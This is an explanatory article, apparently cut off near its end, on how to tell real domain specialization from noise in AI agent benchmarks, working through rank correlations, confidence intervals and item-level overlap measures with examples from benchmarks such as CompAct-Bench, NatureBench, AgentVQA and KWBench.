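# Cross-model agreement and per-item disagreement as measures of domain specialization in agent benchmarks

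## What a benchmark's score table shows, and what counts as specialization

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a database. Developers and buyers use benchmarks to compare agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. Many agent benchmarks cover several kinds of work, or domains, such as software engineering, web navigation and customer service, and the papers that introduce them often report that different models lead in different domains. *OmniaBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for general-purpose agents, is typical in treating changes in ranking between domains as a sign that models with similar total scores may have different strengths. Those changes may reflect real differences between the models or chance results on a few dozen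 tasks, and telling which requires a careful look at what goes into a score.

### From single runs to a score table

A language model on its own only produces text. The software that makes it an agent is called the scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, describe the scaffold as managing state, giving the model access to tools and translating its outputs into actions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, also count the prompts as part of it. A benchmark for agents therefore always tests a model and a scaffold together, as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also notes in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The term "model" needs clarifying too, since Hardy and colleagues count one language model at two settings of reasoning effort as two models.

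An item is one test task in a benchmark, also called a "task", "case" or "problem" in some papers. For example, an item might require the agent to book a flight for a customer. The agent reads the request, queries the airline's database several times and finishes with a message that the flight is booked. A grader (a program, another language model or a person) then decides whether the agent succeeded. In Anthropic's version of this example, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of the agent's final message.

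A run is one attempt by one agent at one item. Repeated runs can end differently, because language models usually generate text partly at random and a small early mistake can lead to larger ones over many steps. So an agent has a success rate on each item, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another, and a single run shows only whether it succeeded that time.

The score table has one row per model and one column per item. Each cell holds a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a failure, or the share of runs that passed. The columns are grouped by domain. Averaging a model's row over one domain's columns gives its score in that domain, and averaging the whole row gives its leaderboard score.

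Each round of averaging loses information. If two models each pass 12 of the 20 items in a domain, both score 60%, whether they passed the same 12 items or had as few as 4 in common. Every benchmark run already generates a full record of item results, but evaluators routinely discard it and keep only the averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues for publishing that record.

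### Specialization as an interaction

Two small invented tables show what to look for once the items have become domain scores. The numbers are percentages of items passed. In the parallel table, three models take the same tests:

| Parallel table | Coding | Web navigation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model C | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 70 | 50 | 60 |

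Every model scores 20 points lower on web navigation than on coding. That drop is shared difficulty, the part of a domain's (or an item's) difficulty that is the same for every model. A leads B by 10 points and B leads C by 10 points in both domains. No model specializes, although A's developer could truthfully say that its model is "strongest at coding".

In the crossed table, the order of the models reverses:

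| Crossed table | Coding | Web navigation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Average | 70 | 50 | 60 |

The domain averages are still 70 and 50, so they don't distinguish the two tables. We can predict each cell by starting with the overall average and adding how far the model and the domain each stand above or below it. For A on coding in the parallel table, that gives 60 + 10 + 10 = 80, which is A's actual score, and the predictions for the other cells are also exact. In the crossed table both models average 60, so the prediction for each is 70 on coding and 50 on web navigation. A scores 10 points above the prediction on coding and 10 below it on web navigation, while B does the opposite.

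These leftovers are an interaction, meaning score variation that belongs to a pairing, such as a particular model with a particular domain, rather than to either alone. *Interaction effect* (Garofalo, Giovagnoli and colleagues, 2022) defines an interaction more generally as the impact of one factor changing with the level of another. Specialization is a lasting interaction in a model's favor, an advantage in a domain beyond what the model's overall level and the domain's shared difficulty predict.

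*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to single items. Without specialization, a model's chance of passing an item is σ(θ − d), where θ is the model's capability, d is the item's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. With specialization, the chance becomes σ(θ − d + p·f), where p·f measures how well the model's particular propensities, p, match the item's features, f. If p·f is zero for every model and item, the chance of passing depends only on capability and difficulty.

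One model's scores can't establish specialization. A's 80 and 40 might only mean that the web items are hard. Adding B's scores doesn't show which model is unusual, because after accounting for each model's average and each domain's difficulty, the remaining differences for two models are always equal and opposite. We need other models' scores in the same two domains to tell whether A is unusually uneven or B is unusually even.

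An interaction can also leave the order of the models unchanged, and whether it appears can then depend on the scale. Suppose model A scores 90% on coding and 75% on web navigation, while model B scores 75% and 50%. A's lead grows from 15 percentage points on coding to 25 on web navigation, which looks like a special strength on the web. But A's odds of passing are three times B's in both domains (9 to 1 against 3 to 1 on coding, and 3 to 1 against 1 to 1 on web navigation), so there is no interaction when the models are compared by the ratio of their odds. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper that analyses yes-or-no responses, describes how two factors can be additive on one scale and interact on another. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, also from psychology, explains that some order-preserving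 change of scale can always remove an interaction that does not reverse the order, but no such change can remove a reversal. A reversal is therefore harder to explain away, provided the scores themselves are sound.

Another mistake, which can occur whatever the choice of scale, is to infer an interaction because a difference is statistically significant in one group and not in another. Garofalo and colleagues warn against this. Suppose A beats B by 60% to 50% on both 400 coding items and 30 web items. A standard test will find the coding lead significant but not the web lead, because 30 items are too few. Reporting that A is better "only at coding" would mistake this difference in sample size for specialization. Specialization would require the two leads to differ, and here they are equal.

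### What depends on the answer

Price aside, someone choosing a model for one kind of work can ignore the domain scores in the parallel table, because A is the best choice for every kind of work. In the crossed table, the best choice depends on the work. Such decisions are a large part of why people run benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute on its draft guidance, mentions procurement and implementation among the decisions that evaluation reports inform.

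The same issue arises on a larger scale with a router, a program that sends each request to one of several models, usually to save money. If the scores in the crossed table are reliable, a router that sends coding to A and web navigation to B scores 80% and 60%. Its average is 70%, compared with 60% for either model alone. On the parallel table, no assignment of domains to models scores higher than using A for everything. Routing between a cheap and an expensive model may still save money in that case, but the saving comes from differences in price and overall ability.

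The number of items a benchmark's designers write for each domain can determine which agent leads the leaderboard. A and B tie in the crossed table only because the two domains count equally. If three quarters of the items were coding items, A would lead by 70 to 60, and if three quarters were web items, B would lead by 60 to 50. In the parallel table, changing the mix changes every agent's score but not the ranking. The debate over whether one score can summarise an agent's ability is mainly about how closely real agents resemble the parallel table.

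### Other reasons two models differ on an item

When one model passes an item and another fails it, the difference may reflect specialization, but overall ability is a simpler explanation and often the one to consider first. In every domain, a stronger model passes items that a weaker one fails. Shared difficulty does not separate the models because, as Hardy and colleagues explain, the effect of a uniformly hard item cancels out of a comparison when all the models face the same items.

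Run noise, the variation between repeated runs of the same agent on the same item, can also produce a disagreement. If two models each have a 50% chance of passing an item, a single run of each will give different results half the time, as will two runs of the same model. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark paper about agents that operate a scientific simulator, rightly concludes that for agents this unstable, accuracy from one run estimates expected accuracy but does not describe what the model can do on specific items.

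A model's score also depends on which items happened to end up in the benchmark. For example, 8 of 30 coding items might involve a software library that one model uses well, when another set of 30 would have had only two. The model's advantage on those 8 items is real and will persist however often the evaluators repeat the runs, but it is an advantage with one library, not with coding in general. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes the human counterpart, which test designers call the person-by-task interaction, where a person's score depends on which tasks that person happens to get. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions, and a claim that a model is good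 at coding is about generalized accuracy.

The scaffold can favour one model over another. For example, a web scaffold may give the model either screenshots or the text of the page, and a model that reads images well will gain from the screenshots. If the benchmark uses a different scaffold in each domain, a good fit between model and scaffold will look like specialization in the domain. Hardy and colleagues count that fit as signal for someone choosing a complete system to deploy, and as error for someone ranking the underlying models.

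A scaffold can also hide differences between models. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) write a score as S(m, c, j), a function of the model m, the scaffold c and the scorer j. They point out that a leaderboard fixes c and j but presents the score as a property of m alone. If the scaffold itself retries failed requests, removes duplicate records and submits the answer, the model has few decisions left to make, and a weak model may score much like a strong one.

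Finally, the grading may be faulty. Anthropic describes a kind of defect found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. An item asks for a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests check only one location. A model that usually saves files there will pass, while an equally capable model that usually saves them elsewhere will fail. A few such items in the same domain are enough to make a model look like a specialist.

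Each cell of the score table combines all of these sources of variation. With repeated runs and enough items, statistical methods can estimate how much each source contributes, but many benchmark papers rely on simpler measures.

### Two families of measures

One family of measures ranks the models by score in each domain and calculates how closely the rankings agree. The coding and web rankings are identical in the parallel table and exactly reversed in the crossed table. The other family measures disagreement on single items, which are the columns of the score table. It uses either the spread of the models' scores on an item or how often one model passes where another fails.

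These measures use different parts of the data. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models condense an agent's working context during long tasks, notes that its correlations between domains use each model's accuracy in a domain, not paired outcomes on tasks, and therefore describe the consistency of rankings. Two models can disagree on many items and still have identical scores in every domain if the disagreements balance out within each domain.

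For both families, a pattern is evidence of specialization only if it would recur with new items and new runs. Some benchmarks make it possible to check this. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) keeps 80 of its 240 tasks private, compares each model's scores on the public and private sets, and also compares two separate runs of the same tasks. A similar check for the crossed table would be to run both models on new coding and web items and see whether A still leads on coding and B on web navigation. If the reversal disappears when the models repeat the old items, run noise is the likely cause. If it persists in the repeats but disappears with new items, it was probably specific to the original items.

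A pattern that appears both times may still come from the scaffold or the grader, since these stay the same and will favour the same model again. Ruling out these causes requires rerunning the benchmark with a different scaffold and a different grader.

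## Rank correlation across models

A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same things. It runs from −1, when one ordering reverses the other, through 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. Ranks suit benchmark results because scores from different domains are rarely comparable. A score of 50% may be excellent in one domain and poor in another. However, ranks don't show how far apart the scores are, so a lead of one item counts as much as a lead of thirty.

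### The coefficients, worked by hand

This example uses scores from *CompAct-Bench*. Partway through a task, a model summarises an agent's history in about a tenth of its original length, and a separate agent tries to finish the task from the summary. The table shows the percentage of tasks finished using summaries from each of the five models with the highest overall scores. Each model's rank among the five is in brackets.

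| Model | Search | Coding | Workspace | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 (1) | 81.2 (1) | 40.0 (3) | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 (2) | 75.0 (4) | 56.0 (1) | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6 (4) | 79.2 (2) | 32.0 (4) | 10 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 51.9 (3) | 76.0 (3) | 20.0 (5) | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.3 (5) | 72.4 (5) | 44.0 (2) | 12 |

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. Without ties it reduces to

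ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Between search and coding, Gemini drops from second to fourth, Kimi rises from fourth to second and the others stay put. So Σd² = 4 + 4 = 8, and ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

Kendall's tau counts pairs of models instead. A pair is concordant if the same model leads in both rankings, and discordant if the lead changes hands. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

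τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Five models make ten pairs. Three of them switch order between search and coding (Gemini and GPT, Gemini and Kimi, GPT and Kimi), so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. The same two rankings have a rho of 0.6. Tau is usually smaller than rho, so it makes no sense to compare one paper's tau with another paper's rho.

Ties are common when a domain has few items. For rho, tied models share the average of the ranks they would have occupied, and the ordinary correlation formula replaces the shortcut above. For tau, the usual correction is

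τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)),

where N is the number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. Suppose we add HY3, the sixth-placed model, which ties with DeepSeek on search and beats only DeepSeek on coding. Of the 15 pairs, 11 are now concordant, 3 are discordant and 1 is tied on search, so τ_b = 8/√(14 × 15) = 0.55.

Kendall's W extends the idea to more than two rankings. Add up each model's ranks over the m rankings, and let S be the sum of squared differences between these totals and their mean. Then

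W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

When models tie, the denominator decreases by m times the sum of t³ − t over every group of t tied models. In the table the totals average 9, so S = 16 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 34 and W = 12 × 34/(9 × 120) = 0.38. This is almost no agreement. W equals (1 + (m − 1)r)/m, where r is the average rho over all pairs of rankings, so three unrelated rankings give a W of about 0.33, not 0. Here the three rhos are 0.6, 0.1 and −0.5, which average 0.07.

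### Between domains, between models and between benchmarks

Papers apply these coefficients to three different comparisons, often under the same name.

| Comparison | What it ranks | A high value means | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two domains | Models | Both domains put the models in the same order | The order changes, through specialization or noise |
| Between two models | Domains or items | Both models find the same things hard | The models find different things hard, or the scores are noisy |
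| Between two benchmarks | Models | Both benchmarks put the models in the same order | The benchmarks measure different abilities, differ in scaffold or scoring, or are noisy |

The correlation between domains is the one that bears directly on whether the best model depends on the type of work, but it averages over all the models and can hide a specialist. If 12 models have the same order in two domains, except that one moves from eighth to third and pushes five others down a place, rho is still 0.90. If a single model moves from last to first, rho falls to 0.54, but a general reshuffling could produce the same value. If a model's lead grows from one domain to the next without changing any ranks, rho does not change.

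The correlation between models is the easiest to misread. In this invented example, two models take tests in four domains:

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 55 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 55 |

Both models score highest in domain 1 and lowest in domain 4, with the other two domains in the same order, so rho is 1. Yet A leads by 10 points in domains 1 and 3, and B leads by 10 points in domains 2 and 4. If these scores are reliable, both models specialize, and a router that picks the better model for each domain averages 60 instead of 55. Rho does not reflect this because the domains differ in difficulty by up to 60 points, while the models differ by only 10. A high correlation between models is therefore evidence of shared difficulty, but it does not rule out specialization.

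### How much 12 models can show

Across all 12 models, *CompAct-Bench* reports a rho between domains of 0.62 for search and coding, 0.53 for search and workspace tasks, and 0.26 for coding and workspace tasks. It concludes that models good at summarising in one domain tend to be good at it in the others, but that the domains test complementary aspects of the skill, so testing only one would give an incomplete ranking.

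Whether the numbers support this depends on their uncertainty. An approximate confidence interval for rho uses the Fisher transform, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the error is roughly the same everywhere:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), with a standard error of about 1.03/√(n − 3).

For ρ = 0.62, z is 0.725. With 12 models the standard error is 1.03/3 = 0.343, so the 95% interval for z is 0.725 ± 1.96 × 0.343, or 0.05 to 1.40. Transforming back gives an interval for ρ of 0.05 to 0.88.

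| Domains | Rho | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Search and coding | 0.62 | 0.05 to 0.88 |
| Search and workspace | 0.53 | −0.08 to 0.85 |
| Coding and workspace | 0.26 | −0.39 to 0.73 |

The correlations of 0.62 and 0.26 are not statistically distinguishable. Their confidence intervals overlap, but that is only a rough guide because both correlations use the coding scores of the same 12 models. A test that accounts for this puts the difference at about 1.3 standard errors, when about 2 would be needed. Estimating a correlation of 0.62 to within 0.1 either way would take roughly 160 models, more than almost any agent benchmark will test.

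The interval is also too narrow because it treats the models as a random sample. Three developers contribute two models each, and models from the same developer probably resemble each other. The interval does not correct for noise in the scores, which tends to pull a correlation toward zero. The workspace domain has only 25 tasks, compared with 79 for search and 96 for coding, so its correlations would probably be the lowest even if summarising were a single skill.

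The domains also use different agents to finish the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 for search and coding and GPT-5.5 Codex for workspace. A model whose summaries suit one of these agents better than the other will change rank between domains for that reason alone. The correlations show some agreement between search and coding, but the data are not enough to tell whether the workspace ranking is really different.

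### Single competencies against the average

A variant of comparing domains is to compare models' scores on each narrow skill with their overall scores. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh et al., 2026) generates multiple-choice questions from textbooks and sorts them into competencies, such as tax planning or life insurance. The models answer questions rather than work as agents, but the statistical problem is the same. For each competency, the paper correlates the models' accuracy on it with their average accuracy over all competencies, separately for six commercial and six open models.

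| Benchmark | Competencies | Commercial models, mean / median rho | Open models, mean / median rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate finance | 20 | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.75 |
| Personal finance | 11 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.70 |

Islam and colleagues argue that because many of the correlations fall short of 1, average accuracy hides meaningful differences between competencies. However, the personal finance benchmark has 199 questions, or about 18 per competency, and rankings based on 18 questions would differ from the overall ranking even if no model specialized. The correlations should therefore be compared with those that noise alone would produce. The average also includes the competency itself, which creates a smaller bias toward higher correlations.

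With six models, a single rho of 0.84 has an approximate interval of 0.06 to 0.98. Averaging over 20 competencies reduces the noise somewhat, but the 20 measurements aren't independent because they all use the same six models. The gap between commercial models (0.84) and open models (0.70) is therefore weak evidence that open models are less consistent.

The accuracies can be more informative than the correlations. On debt management and mortgages, a competency with about 19 questions, the open models Gemma 12B and Gemma 27B score 32% and 37%. Four other open models, all built on Qwen models, score between 0% and 5%, although two of them are the strongest open models overall. Noise is unlikely to explain such a large reversal, but a gap in financial knowledge may not explain it either. Guessing among the five options would score about 20%. Scores far below that could come from wrong options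 designed to match common mistakes, or from answers that the grader couldn't read. The correlation for this competency would be low under any of these explanations.

### What six domains can establish

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *NatureBench*, report some of the highest correlations in the agent literature, and these are between models. The benchmark has 90 tasks from six scientific domains. Each task takes a problem from a paper in a Nature-family journal, and the agent has to match the paper's published result without seeing its method. For ten agents, the researchers ranked the six domains by how often the agent succeeded. They then compared each agent's ranking with a consensus ranking, based on the median success rate in each domain:

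| Domain | Tasks | Median success rate of ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational reasoning | 5 | 60.0% |
| Protein biology | 16 | 37.5% |
| Cellular omics | 31 | 35.5% |
| Physical modeling | 13 | 26.9% |
| Molecular design | 11 | 18.2% |
| Biomedical modeling | 14 | 17.9% |

The agents' rank correlations (rho) with this consensus range from 0.71 to 1.00, and nine of the ten are at least 0.77. The paper concludes that the variation between domains is largely shared across agents.

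The consensus includes each agent's own results, which raises that agent's correlation with it. The effect is small, since removing each agent from the consensus before comparing the two leaves the range of correlations at 0.71 to 1.00.

The small number of domains matters more. Six domains can be ordered in only 720 ways, so a random order matches a given one quite well fairly often. With six domains, rho must reach 0.886 to pass a two-sided 5% test. Seven of the ten agents reach this threshold, but Claude Opus 4.6 (0.71), Kimi K2.6 (0.77) and MiniMax-M2.7 (0.83) do not. The approximate interval for 0.71 runs from −0.26 to 0.97, although the approximation is crude with so few domains. So for some agents, these data can't establish even that the agent shares the common order.

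Together, the ten agents give much stronger evidence of agreement. Kendall's W for their rankings is 0.83, while ten unrelated rankings would average 0.1 and reach 0.83 less than once in a million times. The agents clearly find the same parts of this benchmark hard, but that result may not extend beyond these 90 tasks to the six sciences themselves. Relational reasoning ranks as easiest based on only five tasks, and eight of the ten agents solved exactly three of them. Molecular design and biomedical modeling differ by only 0.3 percentage points.

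These correlations do not settle whether the agents specialize. The domain rankings of two strong agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, have a rho of 0.89. Yet Claude succeeds on 45.5% of the molecular design tasks and GPT on 18.2%, while GPT leads on biomedical modeling by 35.7% to 21.4%. These leads could reflect specialization, but they amount to only three tasks out of 11 and two out of 14.

The scores published in *NatureBench* also allow a comparison between domains, which the paper does not emphasise. Over all 12 agents in its main results, rho is 0.74 between protein biology and cellular omics, but only 0.29 between molecular design and biomedical modeling. The same results give uniformly high correlations between models, from 0.71 to 1.00, but these are not evidence that the same agents lead in every domain, which has to be tested with correlations between domains. The correlation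 of 0.29 doesn't demonstrate specialization either, because with 12 agents its interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.75.

### Agreement with other benchmarks

Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVQA*, conclude from correlations between benchmarks that strong general visual reasoning does not reliably predict agentic competence. Their benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about situations an agent might face, with 200 in each of five domains: web agents, egocentric (first-person) videos, games, spatial planning and robotics. For a subset of their 22 models, they compared overall rankings on AgentVQA with rankings on samples from three established benchmarks. The rank correlation (rho) was 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (image questions from many disciplines), 0.59 with GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (chart reading).

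Even with all 22 models, the interval would be 0.33 to 0.85 for the highest correlation and 0.01 to 0.73 for the lowest, so the order of the three benchmarks is uncertain. The samples were also small, with 250 questions for each of the two visual benchmarks and 150 for GPQA-Diamond.

A better standard of comparison is the rank correlation between AgentVQA's own domains. Calculated from the published scores of all 22 models, rho ranges from 0.59 to 0.86 across pairs of domains. It is highest between games and spatial planning, and lowest between web agents and spatial planning and between web agents and egocentric videos, at 0.59 in both cases. The correlation between AgentVQA as a whole and GPQA-Diamond is also 0.59. The comparison is rough, because the sets of models differ and a whole benchmark is less noisy than one domain. Still, the data don't show a clear boundary between agentic tasks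 and conventional questions.

Gupta and colleagues point out that no model leads every domain, and describe the models' capabilities as highly uneven. GPT-5.6-sol leads on web agents, Qwen3.7 Flash on egocentric videos and Gemini 3.7 Flash on the other three domains. But Qwen's lead is 72.5% to 69.0%, or seven questions out of 200, and two domains can easily have different leaders even when their overall rankings are closely correlated.

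AgentVQA's strongest positive result is its agreement with SpatialWorld, a benchmark in which agents act in simulated environments. Over 12 shared models, AgentVQA's spatial planning ranking has a rho of 0.895 with SpatialWorld's physical track. The interval is about 0.65 to 0.97, so the agreement is real, and cheap questions can replace expensive simulations when the aim is to rank models on this kind of task. AgentVQA also treats the lower correlations between its other domains and SpatialWorld as evidence that agentic competence is a collection of separate capabilities. This inference is much less secure, because with 12 models even a correlation of 0.70 has an interval that reaches 0.91, which is above the 0.895 for spatial planning.

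### What to report

Before most current agent benchmarks existed, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 50 language-model benchmarks in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* and found that arbitrary choices could change the conclusion about whether benchmarks agree. For example, Kendall's tau between two popular chatbot benchmarks ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models the comparison included. Agreement was also lower among models of similar strength than across the whole range, and the top three models were almost never the same from one benchmark to another.

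Their recommendations are still useful:

- Include at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range of those available.
- Compare a benchmark with an aggregate of several relevant benchmarks, not with a single one. They combine benchmarks by averaging each model's win rate against the others.
- Report agreement at several levels of detail, for example among groups of 5, 10 and 20 models that are adjacent in the ranking.
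- Judge whether a correlation is high by comparing it with the correlations that other benchmarks have with the same reference, not by a fixed cut-off.

The last recommendation matters because different coefficients give different values for the same data. Perlitz and colleagues found a consistent gap between Kendall's tau and the Pearson correlation of scores, yet some earlier papers had applied the same threshold to both.

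*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows only part of this advice. It scores a benchmark by its average tau with other benchmarks in the same field, which avoids dependence on a single reference, and reports how much the result varies. But it uses fixed cut-offs, calling an average above 0.7 high, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and below 0.4 low. Of the 15 benchmarks tested, 11 rate as high, and the lowest is AIME 2024, a mathematics exam, at 0.52.

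Those high values probably result largely from the choice of models. The 11 models range from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and large models beat very small ones at almost everything. One field groups instruction following, emotional intelligence and graduate-level knowledge, yet most of its benchmarks still have correlations above 0.7. These correlations don't show that the three are the same ability, or that models of similar size would rank in the same order across benchmarks.

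Qian and colleagues acknowledge that using benchmarks to judge benchmarks is circular. They try to limit this by choosing widely used references, averaging over several of them and adding two measures that need no reference. They set explicit targets for benchmark developers on those two measures but not on tau. This seems sensible, because a low correlation can be interpreted in different ways. *Benchmark²* treats it as a sign of lower quality, while *AgentVQA* treats it as evidence that the benchmark measures something new. Noise also lowers the correlation, so a new benchmark with too few items could look original only because its ranking is unreliable.

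A paper making claims about specialization should also state which of the three comparisons it made, how it handled ties, and the interval around each correlation. *CompAct-Bench* does better than most because it names the comparison, gives the number of models, and publishes the scores behind the correlations. It gives intervals for the models' accuracies but not for the correlations, where they would have shown how weak the evidence is that 0.62 and 0.26 differ.

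## Disagreement on single test items

Measures of disagreement on single items can detect differences that cancel out in domain averages. They are also far noisier than rank correlations, because a model's score on an item often comes from just one run.

### The measures, worked on one benchmark

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) reports unusually sharp disagreement between leading models. The benchmark has 223 tasks from professional work and tests whether a model recognises, without a hint, what kind of problem it faces. In one task, a buyer's offer to acquire a company expires in 48 hours. The model should treat the deadline as a sign that the buyer thinks the company is underpriced, not just check the price against a financial model. Another language model judges each answer against 15 criteria, and the answer passes only if it meets all the mandatory ones, usually five.

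Of the 16 models in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the most tasks and GPT-5.4 came second, but they had only 26 passes in common:

| | GPT-5.4 passed | GPT-5.4 failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 passed | 26 | 35 | 61 |
| Opus 4.6 failed | 21 | 141 | 162 |
| Total | 47 | 176 | 223 |

(Opus has results for only 219 tasks, so the table counts the other four as failures.)

Several measures summarise a table like this:

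- The disagreement rate is the share of items that one model passes and the other fails. Here it is (35 + 21)/223 = 25%.
- The Jaccard overlap is the number of items that both models pass, divided by the number that at least one passes. Here it is 26/82 = 31.7%. It ignores the 141 tasks that both models failed.
- Phi is the ordinary correlation between the two models' columns of passes and failures. If a, b, c and d are the four inner cells, read row by row, then φ = (ad − bc)/√((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)). Here it is 0.32.
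- Cohen's kappa compares the rate of agreement with the rate that chance would produce. The models agree on 74.9% of tasks, and unrelated models with the same pass rates would agree on 63.1%, so kappa is (0.749 − 0.631)/(1 − 0.631) = 0.32.

Maloo reports only the Jaccard overlap. The phi and kappa values and the estimates of chance below are new calculations from the published counts.

Phi and kappa correct for the tasks that two models would both pass by chance. If the passes of Opus and GPT were unrelated, the two would share about 61 × 47/223 = 13 tasks. They share twice that many, so some tasks are easier for both. Their overlap of 31.7% is well above the 13.5% expected for unrelated models, even though it looks low.

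With more than two models, some papers report the standard deviation of the scores on each item. When each model has one run, this gives no information beyond the item's pass rate. If a share q of the models passes, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when half of them pass, whether those are the strongest half or a random half. Averaging several runs makes the measure more informative, but noise still inflates it. If eight models each have a 50% chance of passing an item, their scores will typically have a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 from single runs and about 0.2 from averages of five runs.

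Two other measures for groups are the number of items that exactly one model passes and the share that at least one model passes, which is the group's coverage. Eight of the models in *KWBench* cover 113 tasks, or 50.7%, compared with 27.9% for Opus alone, and 44 of those tasks are ones that only one model passes. Papers on routing often call coverage the oracle score, because a router could reach it only by knowing in advance which model would pass. The oracle gap is the difference between this score and the best single model's score.

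### The case that the disagreement is real

Maloo reasons that if a stronger model could do everything a weaker one could, all 47 of GPT's passes would be among Opus's 61, and their Jaccard overlap would be 47/61 = 77%. The actual overlap is 31.7%. Across all pairs of the eight models, the average is 29.3%, and no pair exceeds 45%. Maloo acknowledges that a single ability plus measurement noise could still produce these figures, but argues that they are not what a single-ability account would predict.

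On the KWBench website, *Models Solve Different Tasks* argues that if the strict pass rule were adding noise, the tasks passed by the top models would overlap a lot, because the models would all be "rolling the same dice". It also argues that an arbitrary rule would not leave 44 tasks with a single solver, since models of similar ability should pass them too. Finally, it cites the almost equal average quality scores of Opus and GPT (0.816 and 0.819) on the 26 tasks both passed as evidence that the rule separates answers that found the key insight from answers that missed it.

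Maloo adds that pass rates vary widely by type of task, which a rule that was merely strict would not produce.

### What chance would produce

The dice argument has the effect of noise backwards. Independent noise lowers overlap. Suppose a model passes each item in some set with probability p, and never passes any other item. In two runs, it passes an item both times with probability p² and at least once with probability 2p − p². So the expected overlap between its own two runs is approximately

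J = p²/(2p − p²) = p/(2 − p).

This overlap is 0.82 when p is 0.9, 0.54 when p is 0.7, and 0.33 when p is 0.5. A model that passes half the time therefore overlaps with itself about as much as Opus overlaps with GPT.

Two runs of one erratic model could reproduce most of the table above. If the model passed 108 of the 223 tasks half the time and never passed the other 115, the runs would average 54 passes each, with 27 tasks passed by both and 81 by at least one. The actual figures are 26 and 82. The totals in the table differ by 14 passes, and two such runs would differ by at least that much less than 10% of the time, so Opus is probably stronger overall than GPT. But the 31.7% overlap alone can't distinguish two specialists from one erratic model.

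The 44 tasks with a single solver are a better argument. If eight models each had a 50% chance of passing each of the 108 tasks, only about three tasks would have exactly one solver. But when every model has a 10% chance of passing a task, exactly one of the eight will pass it 38% of the time, and a benchmark this hard may contain many such tasks.

The second row below describes eight hypothetical, identical models whose chance of passing varies from task to task. It assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, with its mean and spread matched to the real counts.

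| Number of models that pass | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in KWBench | 110 | 44 | 22 | 13 | 7 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tasks expected from eight identical models | 114 | 36 | 22 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Identical models would leave about 36 tasks solved by only one model, and the difference from the observed 44 is within the range of chance. Their average overlap would be about 30%, which necessarily matches the observed value because these counts determine it.

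None of this shows that the models are identical. A task that one model always passes and the other seven never pass also has one solver. With one run per model, we can't distinguish that case from one in which identical models got different results by chance.

The other arguments don't settle the matter either. Two runs of the same model would also have nearly equal quality scores on the tasks that both passed, so equal quality doesn't show that a model would pass the same tasks again. Differences in pass rate between types of task show shared difficulty. (Whether each model's passes cluster in particular domains is a separate question, which needs its own test.)

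The pass rule may amplify noise. If an answer has an independent 87% chance of meeting each of five criteria, it has a 50% chance of meeting all five. According to KWBench, Opus failed 55 tasks by a single mandatory criterion and GPT failed 77. Some of these failures will recur in other runs, because the missing criterion is often the key insight, but these are also the tasks where another run could most easily change the result. The judging may also add noise. Maloo used one judge model and acknowledges that the benchmark still needs checks with several judges.

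### The missing baseline

The overlap between two models is best compared with the overlap between repeated runs of each model. An overlap of 31.7% between Opus and GPT would be strong evidence that the models differ if two runs of Opus shared 80% of their passes, but hardly any evidence if those runs shared 35%.

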